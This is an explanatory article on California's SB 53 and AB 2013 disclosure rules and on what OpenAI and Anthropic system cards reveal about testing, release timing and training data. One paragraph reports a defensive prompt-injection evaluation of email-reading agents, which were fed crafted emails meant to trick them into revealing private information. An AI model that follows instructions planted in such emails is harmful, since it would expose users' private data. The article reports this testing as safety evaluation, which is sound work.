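OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 does not narrow the model's scope, because it does not tell people to avoid personal uses, and the company tests its models for many of those uses. On a test of health questions that clinicians might ask, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 out of 100, up from 32.9 for the previous Instant model. OpenAI also tested whether the model encouraged emotional dependence and how it responded to people at risk of self-harm. It tested GPT-6 Astra separately with the protections it uses for under-18s, and reported better results than the previous model in all six categories.

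OpenAI has also published results in which a new model did worse than its predecessor. In difficult conversations involving gore, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable answers 70% of the time, down from 87%. Its score for sexual content fell from 86% to 81%. OpenAI still released the model, with an extra filter for graphic sexual content and further limits for users it believed were under 18. The test uses examples that earlier models handled badly, so ordinary users would see far fewer bad answers. But a customer building an app for teenagers could learn more from these scores than from a general statement of intended use.

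OpenAI's tests of dots are an example of a developer expanding a product's scope and providing some evidence for the new uses. Because dots read their users' email, OpenAI put them through 100 simulated runs, each with 334 ordinary emails and 166 designed to trick them into actions such as revealing private information, and found no successful attacks. In another test, dots had to keep track of what they could and could not do across a series of tasks. OpenAI flagged moderate mistakes in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. These results are useful evidence of a weakness in long assignments, though no set of tests could cover agents "built to handle everything".

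Anthropic also tests some uses that its usage policy does not declare as purposes. It says people use Claude to discuss politics, so it compares the model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Without added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated both sides evenly in 97.9% of pairs, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Another Claude model graded the answers, so an outside check would make the result more convincing.

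Neither company has to disclose in its transparency report how many people use a model for each purpose or in each language, so readers cannot tell whether the company tested the uses that matter most.

### Releases without a new report

When system cards were voluntary, a developer could call a model experimental and publish the system card later, or decide that the model was not advanced enough to need one. SB 53 makes both choices harder because the duty to publish depends on computing power and on whether the developer has released the model, with no exception for models the developer calls experimental.

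SB 53 does not treat giving a model to others as a release if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. This lets a company send an unfinished model to safety testers without first publishing a report. A company could try to stretch the exception by describing a popular product as a test, but that would be hard to defend if thousands of customers were using the product for their ordinary work.

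In 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 when it first offered the model to a small group of partners, rather than using the limited release as a reason to delay. The card included the model's risk ratings for biology and cybersecurity. The case shows that a developer can publish a system card during an early preview, but not that every company will.

A developer could also say that its model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. This test is clearer than asking whether a model is "frontier", but outsiders usually cannot check the figure, and the threshold may miss capable models that developers train more efficiently. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027, and to consider how easily outsiders could verify whether a model is covered.

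A modified model needs a new report only if the changes are substantial, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether they are. A company that releases many small updates could go a long time without publishing a full report, even if together they produce a much better model.

OpenAI has documented some updates in addenda to earlier cards. In late November 2026, the list of recent updates on its *Deployment safety* page included an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but no separate card for GPT-6.2 Astra, by then one of the strongest models available. The list was short, so a card or addendum may have been elsewhere on the site. If OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was not substantially different from GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 would not have required a new report, but customers would have had good reason to want one.

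Companies do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers must instead send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot request these summaries, and from 2027 the state's annual report will cover safety incidents but not the summaries.

### General answers about training data

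A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. According to CalMatters, the deadline was 1 January 2026 for systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, and developers must publish documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. It must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners and how the data serves the system's intended purpose.

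OpenAI's system cards show how little a general summary can reveal. For its o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, the company said it had used public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this statement no credit on a question about how OpenAI acquired its data. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, after AB 2013's deadline. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it said only that it had trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

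Anthropic gave more detail in its card for Claude 4, including that it paid contractors for data, used data from customers who had opted in and ran its own web crawler. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awarded Anthropic the point. In the 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic names the crawler and says the crawler follows websites' instructions about what it may collect and does not visit pages that need a password. A website owner can use this information to block the crawler, but cannot learn from it which sites Anthropic used or how much text came from each.

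System cards are separate from the documents AB 2013 requires, so a company may disclose more in those documents than in a card. But the required explanation of how data serves a system's intended purpose will reveal little if the company describes that purpose only in general terms. The developer of a medical chatbot would have to explain why its data suits medical questions, while the developer of a general-purpose assistant can say that a wide range of data makes the assistant more useful.
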